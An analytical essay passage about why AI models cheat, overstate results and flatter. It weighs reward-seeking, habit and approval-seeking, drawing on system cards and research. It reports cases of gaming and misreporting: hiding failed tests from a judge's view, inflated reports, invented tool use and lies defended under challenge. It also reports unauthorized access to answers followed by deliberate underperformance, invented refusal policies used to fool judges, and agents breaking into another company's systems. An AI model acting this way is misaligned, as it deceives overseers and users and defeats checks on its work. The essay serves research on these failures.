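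Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company's report on its pre-release tests of the model, describes an incident that looks more like the pursuit of an aim. A judge model was reading the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's transcript and sending it back to work whenever tests seemed to be failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script that produced the judge's message. It reasoned that some of the failing tests were weak evidence of the quality of its solution and that the judge was wrong. It then decided to stop writing the word "failed" and to generate enough passing output to push the earlier failures out of the part the judge could see.

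The model worked out what the judge could see and then changed it, and a simple habit of skipping hard parts doesn't produce a plan like that. But the incident also fits a model that seeks a judge's approval, or one that seeks only permission to stop. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare, and in this case the model apparently believed its work was good.

### How this differs from seeking reward

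An apparent-success-seeker cares about how the work looks, so its behavior should continue when no reward is at stake. It did continue in Greenblatt's projects, where nothing suggests that anyone was scoring the model for training. A strict reward-seeker would have nothing to gain there, unless it was acting on the chance that it was still in training, as Mallen thinks it might. But a learned habit would also continue without a reward, so this observation is only weak evidence against reward-seeking and doesn't help rule out learned habits.

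The misbehavior should also be worst on the tasks that are hardest to check, because unfinished work can most easily pass as finished there. Greenblatt reports this pattern. But tasks that are hard to check are often hard to do, and they were probably graded least accurately in training, so incapacity, habit and reward-seeking would also lead to more false reports on them. A test that separates these explanations would have to vary how easily a user could check the work while keeping its difficulty and the model's past training the same.

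When asked, the models often admit that they didn't finish the task, which is the hardest fact to explain under this hypothesis. A model trying to appear successful would presumably claim to have finished, at least when the user couldn't easily check.

Habit is the simplest explanation for why models admit to gaps in their work when asked. Finishing a long task triggers a glowing summary, but developers have trained the model to answer direct questions honestly. A reward-seeker might also confess, to earn the separate reward that Mallen describes. A model that wants to look successful might confess if it expects the user to check, since admitting the gap looks better than being caught, but this seems a stretch when the question is as routine as whether it completed the full instructions. The admissions therefore count against a single, coherent desire to look successful, but they fit the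 kludge that Greenblatt proposes.

They also make it less likely that the model simply didn't know its work was incomplete. Greenblatt takes them as a sign that it may have known at some level, though he can't tell whether it had this in mind when it wrote the report. When he questioned Opus 4.5 about its imaginary time limits, it agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to exit. He gives this answer little weight, because the model probably understands its own motives no better than another model reading the same transcript would.

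### Actions that never happened

Some models have been slower to confess. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. When a user challenged such claims, it often invented more details to defend them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* collects complaints from users of the released model, including one who found it trying to slip fabricated information into email drafts.

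Sticking to a false story after a challenge is closer to what one would expect from a model that pursues the appearance of success. It could also come from a language model's ordinary tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. Greenblatt's direct questions also differ from Transluce's challenges, because asking whether the work is complete doesn't accuse the model of anything.

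Some fabrications are hard to explain as attempts to look good. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude models that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors, inventions or possibly lies, which might have made the agents' project seem more impressive. But the agents had also made up most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. Inventing an address doesn't help impress the intended recipient, which suggests that at least some of the falsehoods came from carelessness about facts in general.

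### Greenblatt's forecasts and later models

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year this behavior would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the top few obstacles to the models' usefulness. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. Both forecasts cover work as demanding for future models as his projects were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He also thought similar misbehavior would very likely persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about the answer.

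The year runs until April 2027, but there is already some evidence of improvement. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to summarize a record of coding work that went partly wrong, with problems such as failing tests or a feature that nobody built. The request doesn't ask about problems. Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, failed to mention the important ones 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. However, Anthropic also calls the drop fivefold, which would put the Mythos Preview figure at about 19%. In another test, of whether a model would report numbers from visibly flawed data, Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model that never did.

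The gains seem to have lasted into the next generation. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, gave dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Later results are more mixed. Anthropic found in September that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Outside Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol set METR's record for detected cheating two months after Greenblatt's forecast.

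These results are weak evidence about the kind of work Greenblatt had in mind. Anthropic describes its tests of diligence as relatively simple and short, and says the failures are most likely to appear in long sessions. In the summary test, the model also describes a record it didn't produce, so it has less of its own work to protect. Some of the problems Greenblatt complained about recurred in Opus 4.8. Early users reported that it stopped too soon, asked needless questions, and sometimes told them to go to bed.

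A more direct hint of apparent-success-seeking appeared during training, when Opus 4.8 increasingly speculated about how a grader would assess its work. In about 0.1% of training episodes, it considered satisfying the grader in ways that departed from the task. In one episode early in training, a user asked it to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed, and it wondered whether the grader's clock was set to an earlier date instead of asking the user what to do. Anthropic says the trend may mean that the model puts the appearance of success ahead of actual success, which is nearly Greenblatt's hypothesis. The company saw no clear cases of such open reasoning in the finished model, and no increase in bad behavior. But when it asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of these findings, the model pointed out that none of the tests was designed specifically to detect a model gaming its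 training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

Greenblatt had already argued against taking such reports at face value, since those for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also sounded reassuring. A company that keeps improving its own measurements may get better scores without a matching change in how its models work on long, unsupervised projects. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the evaluating models come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

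Models also increasingly recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated its situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from one set of automated audits. The figure for Opus 5, released in July, was 32%. Anthropic has said little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse. If a model wants to look good, it has a reason to be honest when it recognizes a test of honesty, so its low rate of misleading summaries might not carry over to a long project that nobody is likely to check.

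## The view that models repeat habits that training reinforced

A simpler explanation, close to Greenblatt's kludge of drives, is that models cheat because training reinforced cheating in similar situations, and not for any further aim. Much of the theory behind this comes from the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward will usually not be what a trained agent wants. Turner's claim is narrower than the habit account. He expected agents to pursue goals, such as getting trash into trash cans, and denied only that reward would be their main one.

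Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without a finished task over a finished task without reward. A model that hard-codes test answers doesn't necessarily qualify, because it may aim to pass the tests rather than to get the reward for passing them. Turner made this point in 2025, after people had begun asking him whether cheating language models had proved him wrong.

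### What reward does to an agent

Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite: that the shop is nearby, that the evening will be fun, that a slice close to the mouth can be bitten. None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same process would have strengthened that thought, and with enough repetition the person might come to care about reward for its own sake. So the most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to already be acting for the sake of reward.

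The word "reward" makes this harder to see because it sounds like something any agent would want, so Turner replaces it with "cognition-updater". In Turner's example, a human trains a robot by pressing a cognition-updater button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The robot eventually works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but this would only make it more likely to press the button again, and nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that.

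The usual objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced humans, who mostly pursue other things. Turner also argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects exactly as much as it favors getting reward.

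Some theorems guarantee that a learning agent will end up with the behavior that earns the most reward. Turner thinks they don't apply here because they require far more exploration than a real agent can do; a robot that tried every possible action, for example, would soon destroy itself.

### Which steps are facts about the update

Some of this follows from the update formula, where reward is only a multiplier. The point about red objects is also sound, as long as reward and red objects always occur together.

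But in the cases that matter most here, such as the squaring task with its mistaken tenth test, the work that earns reward differs from correct work. Turner's second answer then gives no reason to expect an agent that cares about correct work.

The rest of the argument is conjecture about what a network learns. Turner supposes that the robot's early decisions will be about trash rather than reward, and that these early concerns will last. He also supposes that a robot that cares about trash will avoid the button because it can foresee that pressing it would change what it cares about. He says he is not certain of this, and that describing changes to a network's parameters as English thoughts may be risky.

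In November 2022, Turner also corrected the essay's claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, because policy-gradient training doesn't do so in general. The weaker claim is that training makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, which leaves more open about what happens inside the network.

The conjecture about early decisions has held up least well. When asked why an agent early in training wouldn't think about reward, Turner replied that one might as well ask why it wouldn't think about the color of the walls. That answer is reasonable for a robot that begins training knowing nothing, but a language model has read a great deal about reward before its first episode, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner wrote in the essay that he hadn't analyzed pretrained models, and in 2025 he withdrew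 this part of the argument. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it unprompted. In support, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude toward editing its own reward function. Claude did so in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials.

### Two networks and two levers

One critic of Turner's essay gives an example showing that the training method alone reveals little about whether a model seeks reward. A network with no information about past payoffs chooses between two levers. Only the left lever pays, and the network learns to pull it. If someone swaps the levers after training ends, the network keeps pulling left indefinitely.

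A network with a memory can be trained in the same way, but with its recent payoffs as input and the levers swapped from time to time. After training, when its parameters no longer change, it still responds to a swap by pulling the wrong lever a few times and then switching to the other. It has learned to treat failures as evidence of a swap. If the good lever pays 90% of the time, the bad one pays 10%, and the chance that the levers have just been swapped is one in a thousand, then each failure is nine times as likely after a swap as before one. The odds of a swap rise from 1:999 to 729:999 after three failures and 6,561:999 after four, so a network that reasons well should switch levers after the fourth.

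The same update rule produced a habit in the first network and something much closer to pursuing reward in the second. So Turner is right that reinforcement learning needn't make reward the model's goal, but we can't rule out that it will from the update rule alone. Whether it does depends on what information the model has and how much its training tasks vary, and the case for a general reward-seeker rests on the same two factors.

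### Reflexes and pursuits

In 2026, nostalgebraist distinguished reward-instilled reflexes from flexible reward-pursuit, both of which models can pick up from reinforcement learning. This distinction fits the two networks well. A model acting on a reflex behaves the same way even when the context shows that the behaviour no longer serves its original purpose, while a model pursuing reward responds to new evidence by changing its methods and keeping its goal.

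According to nostalgebraist, two rougher signs can help distinguish a pursuit from a reflex. A pursuit usually requires reasoning, because the right action depends on the details of the situation, while a reflex can occur without it. A pursuit also tends to involve planning over several steps. Neither sign is reliable, since models can do some reasoning without writing it down, and he allows that the two categories may be fuzzy. It is easier to change the evidence and see whether the behavior changes with it.

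He illustrates a reflex for hacking by imagining that every sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) used in training had the same trivial flaw, and that exploiting it always helped with the task. The model might learn the exact command that worked and nothing about escaping from sandboxes in general. On a user's machine, it would start each session with this command, which would fail because it refers to a folder that doesn't exist there. It would try again later, between stretches of useful work, and if asked why, it would give explanations that contradicted one another. This would be annoying, but the agent could never break out of an unfamiliar sandbox.

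Nostalgebraist's real examples are verbal tics, stock phrases and mannerisms that many users find grating. He suspects that they come from model judges that are easy to satisfy. If developers apply the same judge to many kinds of task, and the same phrases always score well, the model doesn't need to work out what the judge will reward each time. The developers presumably wanted text that users would enjoy or trust. But when nostalgebraist gives Claude Fable 5 evidence that a mannerism doesn't work on him, the model agrees and can explain why, even adding correct details that he hadn't mentioned, yet it then uses the mannerism again.

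He interprets Greenblatt's complaints the same way. Opus readily acknowledges that this user dislikes inflated reports, but getting it to stop writing them is nearly impossible. A model that was trying to satisfy the user would stop once it had acknowledged this.

If a model keeps using a mannerism after a user objects to it, that is good evidence that the model isn't trying to please that user. It is weaker evidence that the model isn't seeking approval at all, because the model can't infer from one user's dislike what a judge in training prefers. A model that aimed to satisfy such a judge, and believed the judge liked the mannerism, would keep using it whatever the user said. A model might also try to stop but lack the control, as a person may fail to drop an accent. To rule out that the model is seeking the judge's approval, one would have to change what it believes about the judge.

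### Steering Claude away from thoughts of grading

An experiment in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes close to doing this. It concerns three mannerisms that the model often showed when writing code: flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and declaring that it had followed the user's instructions. Anthropic ran the experiment on a version of the model that differs from the released one in important ways.

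The researchers first looked for a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to being graded. They gave the model the words "The Assistant is writing code:" and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, at the final colon. They did the same for three longer versions. One added that the code was for a training environment and would be graded, another that the assistant was exploiting its judge, and the last that it was using a style that exploits the judge. The difference in activations between the plain version and each longer one gave a direction in the network's activity. They also made a control direction from two sentences about a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

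The researchers then suppressed each direction while the model worked on coding tasks from its own training. They chose the tasks at random from those where Anthropic considers a model judge easiest to exploit, and kept the suppression weak enough to hardly affect the quality of the text. All three mannerisms became less common, and the model earned less of the reward that depends on its behavior. The reward fell most when they suppressed the direction for a style that exploits the judge. The content of the solutions seemed to change little, although Anthropic didn't measure this.

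The result supports nostalgebraist's suspicion about where the tics come from. He thinks it is also consistent with the tics being a reflex, because the model just does less of the same thing instead of finding a better way to impress the judge. My only reason for caution is that a model that pursued a judge's approval should also cut back, since suppressing the thought of a judge removes the reason to please one.

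The experiment changed whether the model had a judge in mind, and left alone what it believed the judge liked.

A second experiment points more clearly toward habit. Anthropic edited some training prompts to look like ordinary use, by making the user's message more realistic and swapping in parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The mannerisms became less common and the reward fell, but signs that the model was thinking about a grader decreased only modestly. Other features of the training prompts must therefore help trigger the mannerisms. This fits habits tied to familiar surroundings, although the measure of grader awareness may have missed some cases.

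### A habit traced to its source

The clearest case of a learned habit is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began often using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The creatures appeared mostly in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared attempts at the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the attempts with those words.

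OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of the creatures became more common with that personality, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI thinks later training helped spread these mentions, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for it to imitate.

Mentioning goblins has no obvious purpose when a user wants a bug fixed. The case shows that a reward can create a habit that persists beyond the conditions in which it was rewarded. However, choosing a word is much simpler than cheating on a test, so cheating may not work the same way.

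### Can habits explain capable cheating?

One objection to this view is that a fixed set of habits should do poorly in new environments, yet recent models do well in many of them. Part of the answer is that skills and motives can generalize separately. A model may write excellent code for an unfamiliar project and still, out of habit, overstate its results in the final summary. Some habits, such as changing whatever is easiest to change when a test keeps failing, are also broad enough to apply to almost any programming task.

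GPT-5.6 Sol is nostalgebraist's example of skill that generalizes further than misbehavior. He says it gives him good advice on software design, which has no answer key, and doesn't try to find one. One of Højmark's co-authors replied that AI companies routinely have models grade such work against written rubrics, so Sol may have been trained on it directly. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI trained Sol on, so they can't tell how much of its good behavior comes from generalization.

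Another objection is that enough reflexes, each sensitive enough to context, would amount to pursuing a goal. One reader compared them to the simple mechanisms that make up an animal's brain. More varied training would make a model's reflexes more sophisticated, and they could draw on facts the model had worked out for other purposes. This objection seems right, and it makes the distinction between habits and goals a matter of degree. The distinction still matters in situations that training never covered. Twenty yes-or-no features of a task can combine in more than a million ways, and no training run will reinforce a separate response to each. If a model keeps finding exploits that suit combinations it has never met, describing it as having a goal will predict its behavior better than listing its habits.

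Improvised exploits with several steps are the most serious problem for this account. Opus 4.8 worked out how much of its transcript a judge could read, then adapted to that limit by planning to push the failures out of view. In 2026, agents also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. Agents that could only repeat exploits learned in training would have failed at the first unfamiliar defense.

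Each step could be a habit, such as inspecting the grading script or trying another route after an error, but something must still keep the steps directed at the same result, which is most of what the objection claims. nostalgebraist doesn't argue that the plan emerged from a sequence of habits. He counts these hacks as real pursuit, and accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, which OpenAI tests by teaching a model that graders and another authority prefer different styles of code. He claims that the everyday misbehavior is reflex, and suggests that pursuit appears mainly in tasks that look graded. Habit therefore looks like a good explanation of tics and perhaps of overselling, but a poor one of the most elaborate cheating.

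### Repairing a habit

If a model cheats from habit, developers should find and fix whatever taught the habit. OpenAI did this with the goblin habit by retiring the Nerdy personality, removing the reward that favored creature words, and filtering those words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it still had the habit, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the creature words. The instruction doesn't remove the underlying habit, and OpenAI published a command that lets users turn the instruction off.

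The training formula shows why fixing the grader may not remove a habit the model has already learned. Once the bonus for goblins is gone, attempts with goblins score the same on average as attempts without them, so the update neither encourages nor discourages goblins. Developers would have to penalize the habit or return to a saved copy of the model from before it formed. Under DeepSeek's formula, even a penalty has no effect if all 16 attempts at a question contain a goblin.

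Better graders may also fail to prevent some cheating. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay from March 2026, distinguishes two uses of the term, which can mean either that a faulty reward reinforces undesired behavior or that a model cheats on a task given in its prompt. The two often occur together, but one can occur without the other, and they call for different remedies. A company can correct every test in its training environments and still release a model that cheats on a customer's tests.

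How a model responds when developers fix a flaw it has been exploiting also depends on why it was cheating. A model that cheats from habit should keep trying the old trick for a while, or go back to honest work. A model that pursues reward, or the appearance of success, should start searching for another flaw.

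## The view that models pursue an evaluator's approval

Suppose the developers correct the mistaken test in the squaring task, but a reviewer still reads the agent's report. A model that seeks the reviewer's approval needs to predict what this reviewer likes, which might be a tidy list of passes or candor about what went wrong. It doesn't need to find another flaw in the tests. In this fourth account, approval is the attitude of the person or model it takes to be its judge. This differs from reward, which is a number in the training process, and from apparent success, which is a property of the work.

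In most episodes the three rise together, but each can come apart from the others:

- A model finds a bug that lets it overwrite the number that the training update uses. The reward rises, although anyone who read the transcript would be appalled.
- A model tells a judge who values honesty that it couldn't do the task. The judge approves, although the work plainly looks unfinished.
- A model answers a mathematics problem with a lone "{". Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tested a judge model that accepted this as correct on 63% of problems. It earns the reward, but nobody would mistake it for finished work.

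### Byrnes's four flavors

Steven Byrnes makes the most direct argument for treating approval separately in *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), a response to nostalgebraist. A loss function is the measure that a stage of training is meant to improve. Byrnes proposes that each loss function produces its own kind of misbehavior, and that more training on it produces more of that misbehavior.

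| What training favors | Resulting misbehavior | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating text | Any human vice | Bing's "Sydney" chatbot, which tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife |
| Human approval | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Passing an automatic check | Ruthless literalism, like a genie's | The Hugging Face break-in |
| A model judge's approval | Lying and trickery | Greenblatt's experience with Claude Opus |

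The difference between the last two rows depends on what the grader can interpret. A test suite accepts any solution that passes its tests, however far it is from what the user wanted. A model judge can roughly interpret the intention behind the instructions, so Byrnes expects it to reject absurdly literal solutions. On hard enough tasks, though, the judge makes mistakes, and misleading it starts to earn reward. The trained model should therefore behave sensibly until tasks get hard and then become misleading, which is the pattern Greenblatt reports.

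Byrnes relies on other people's reports. He classifies behavior rather than motives, according to whose approval training rewarded. His classification doesn't show whether the resulting model wants that approval, since the same training could have produced only a habit of flattery.

Some readers objected to the divisions. One pointed out that human raters often score long transcripts against a written rubric, just as model judges do, and that model judges can replace people in judging matters of taste. Flattery and trickery would then be the same strategy of fooling the grader. Another reader grouped everything except imitation together as sycophancy to the grader. Byrnes replied that the strategies that work on people and on models overlap but don't match exactly.

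There is good evidence for his reply. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had a large model, gpt-oss-120b, score answers to a wide range of requests. They trained smaller judges to predict its scores, then used those judges to train other models. When the small judge reasoned before scoring, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to get high scores from the large judge too, by refusing to help. It invented a usage policy to fit the request, claimed that the request broke it, and added an assessment saying that its refusal was appropriate.

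The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark, the model beat the benchmark's baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models, although its responses would probably not have pleased someone who had asked for a story.

The lone "{" is harder to fit into Byrnes's table, because it is neither a persuasive lie nor something a judge with common sense should accept. But Lyu and colleagues mostly used small judges, and the largest one they tested accepted almost none of their trick answers, so the table may fit strong judges better than weak ones. Byrnes also accepts that a model could learn ruthless literalism by imitating the transcripts of a ruthless model, so we can't always tell from the last stage of training where a flavor came from.

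### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on human approval is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

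OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company believes that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

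The same preference for agreeable answers helped the update pass review. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

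The episode shows that rewarding approval can produce flattery on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o was trying to be liked. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how the same result can arise without any such aim. They study RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers and then train the language model against it. In the idealized case, the trained model's probabilities are

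$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before this training, $r(x,y)$ is the learned reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. Training changes only how often the model gives answers it already gave. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of agreement rise from 3:7 by a factor of about 2.7, so the model agrees 54% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, it agrees 76% of the time.

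Shapira and colleagues show that, in the simplest case, RLHF increases sycophancy if agreement earns more reward on average than correction does. One of Byrnes's readers left out this condition and cited the work as showing that every round of RLHF makes a model more of a yes-man. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that prevents the increase.

A sycophantic model could give different users different answers by always endorsing whatever view the message implies. The variety therefore doesn't show that the model is tailoring its answers to win each user's approval. A model that wanted approval should disagree with a user who clearly enjoys being contradicted.

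OpenAI reduced much of the harm within days by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. Instructions therefore worked better against the flattery than against the overselling, which Greenblatt couldn't stop that way. This doesn't show that the model had been seeking approval, since an instruction can also suppress a habit, as OpenAI's instruction about goblins was meant to do.

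### Fooling a judge without studying it

Tricks that fool model judges can start by accident, just as flattery can, though they look more deliberate. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with a judge model as the only source of reward. They found that they could predict which of the judge's flaws the model would exploit first from just two rates, how often the model already produced a trick answer and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of the two the trick's exposure.

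Suppose the model writes 256 answers per training step. A trick that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A trick that appears in only 0.5% of them but fools the judge 90% of the time earns about one. Training should strengthen the more common trick first, even though the rarer one is better at fooling the judge.

In all 12 of the main runs that led to exploitation, the trick with the highest exposure took off first, while the trick that the judge accepted most often took off first in only six. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model to produce the tricks at chosen rates, because it otherwise produced them too rarely. In control runs without this step, no exploit took hold within 300 training steps.

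Some runs later switched to a more reliable trick. The update formula is enough to explain the switch, although a model that was learning what its evaluator approves of might also be expected to make it. Once most attempts at a question use a trick that works 61% of the time, the average reward is about 0.61. A trick that works 90% of the time earns more than that on average, so training favors it if the model still produces it at all.

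A larger model trained on text about language models and their weaknesses might use the more effective trick from the start. The small model had no information about its judge, so these runs can't rule out approval-seeking in frontier models. They do show that a model can become good at fooling a judge, and even improve its methods, with no evidence that it is reasoning about a judge.

### A separate account or a variety of reward-seeking?

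When a judge's verdict is the reward, a model that seeks the judge's approval behaves almost the same as one that seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues don't try to separate the two. They define reward-seeking broadly enough to include a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake. The grader may be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor in deployment.

With this definition, researchers can study a model by varying what it believes about its grader and measuring how much its behavior changes, without first determining its ultimate goal. The definition also covers tests and monitoring outside training, where there is no reward in the strict sense but a model may still pursue a favorable verdict. It excludes a model that gets high reward through learned habits without representing a grader.

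But it hides the difference between pursuing a good score and pursuing a judge's good opinion, which matters once a model can change the score directly. A model pursuing the score then has a reason to take control of the system that records it, while one pursuing the judge's good opinion has a reason to leave that system alone, or at least to avoid being seen tampering with it, though it may manipulate the judge.

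The definition also divides approval-seeking in two. Pleasing the grader counts as reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues treat users and developers as rival authorities, whose wishes they set against the grader's. A model that flattered users instead of satisfying the grader would therefore appear less reward-seeking on their measure. This division can be awkward to apply. GPT-4o's users, for example, were also partly its graders, because their ratings were part of its reward.

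Seeking approval is a poor explanation for cheating on automatic checks. A test suite cannot approve of anything, unless "approval" just means passing the tests. And probably no judge would approve of agents breaking into another company's systems to find answers.

A better case for the account is an incident that Højmark and colleagues cite from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It gave up some of the score, and some of the appearance of success, to avoid a judge's suspicion. This fits approval-seeking well, but it also fits a reward-seeker that expected to lose the whole score if caught.

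### Whose approval?

This view's predictions depend on whose approval the model pursues. If it pursues the approval of the grader used in training, it should still follow that grader's preferences in ordinary use and adjust little to users who don't share them. Claude Fable 5's persistent mannerisms fit this version of the view.

In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), nostalgebraist considers a version of this view in which Opus oversells its work to convince a dim-witted judge that the user is satisfied. He rejects it because Opus understands that the user is not satisfied. The objection has some merit, since a judge that read the whole conversation would see the user's complaints. But it fails if the model expects the judge to read only the final report, or to reward a confident tone despite the complaints.

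A reader of the same essay suggested that seeking a grader's approval might often be harmless. If the grader applies a complicated rubric and the task resembles real use, the model can't easily guess what will score well, so the safest way to please the grader may be to do what a reasonable user would want.

A model that seeks the user's approval should instead adapt to the particular user. Greenblatt's account for Redwood Research describes some sign of this. The models that made excuses to an AI reviewer were much more responsive when a human user even hinted that something should be done. But ordinary training to follow users' requests would produce the same difference. The models also kept overselling despite Greenblatt's objections, which counts against the idea that they seek the user's approval.

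If this view is right, a model whose judge is another model should try to shape what that judge sees. Opus 4.8, for example, planned to push failed tests out of its judge's view. The model should also change its methods if it learns that a person will review the work instead, since an invented usage policy that wins GPT-4.1's approval would only annoy most people.

A model may seek approval from different judges at different times. Byrnes expects models trained with both automatic checks and model judges to guess from context which one they face, and to behave accordingly. This is plausible, but it makes the approval account easy to adjust after the fact. If a model ignores its user, one can say it was pleasing a grader, and if it ignores a reviewer, that it was pleasing the user. The account predicts behavior only if researchers establish which judge the model has in mind before they look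 at what it does.

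## Whether behavior alone can reveal a model's motive

The other accounts share this difficulty. If researchers can always explain a choice that doesn't fit an account by what the model believed, then observing the model's behavior may never show why it cheats.

### When every account predicts the same act

Bayes' rule gives a precise version of the problem. Take any two accounts, $A$ and $B$, and an act that someone has observed:

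$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{act})}{P(B \mid \text{act})} = \frac{P(\text{act} \mid A)}{P(\text{act} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The last fraction is the relative plausibility of the accounts before the observation. The middle fraction compares how strongly they predicted the act. In the squaring task with its mistaken tenth test, all four accounts predict that the agent will add the line that returns 5. If the act has a probability of 90% under each account, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many episodes of the same kind we observe.

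If an act has a 90% probability under one account of the model's motive and 60% under another, observing it once multiplies the odds in favor of the first account by 1.5. Observing it ten times independently multiplies them by about 58. So behavior can be good evidence about motives, but only in situations where the accounts make different predictions.

Training also can't separate the explanations when they predict the same behavior. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model with the intended motives whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. More varied tasks may not help, because a reward-seeker that can work out what each new grader rewards will score well on those too.

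### Many goals fit one set of choices

A harder version of the problem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out an agent's goals from its actions. Most methods assume that the agent chooses well, apart from random slips. If so, watching it in enough different environments can remove most of the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They were thinking of humans, who make systematic mistakes, but their mathematics applies to any agent.

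They describe an agent with three objects. The policy $\pi$ lists what the agent does in every situation. The reward function $R$ gives a number to each action in each situation. Here it represents what the agent wants, which may differ from the score used in training. The planner $p$ turns those wants into choices, and contains all the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair $(p, R)$ explains the agent if $p(R) = \pi$.

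Suppose an agent always patches its code when a test is wrong, and never reports the test instead. At least three pairs produce this policy:

| Value of patching | Value of reporting | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest value | Patch |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest value | Patch |
| 0 | 0 | Patches, whatever the values are | Patch |

The first agent likes patching, so it patches. The second would rather report the test but always does what it likes least, which is absurd but fits every choice. The third wants nothing and just patches, which is close to a pure habit account. Any other values would also fit in the third row, since the planner ignores them. So even if one knows what an agent would do in every possible situation, its behavior doesn't constrain its goals at all without some assumption about its planner.

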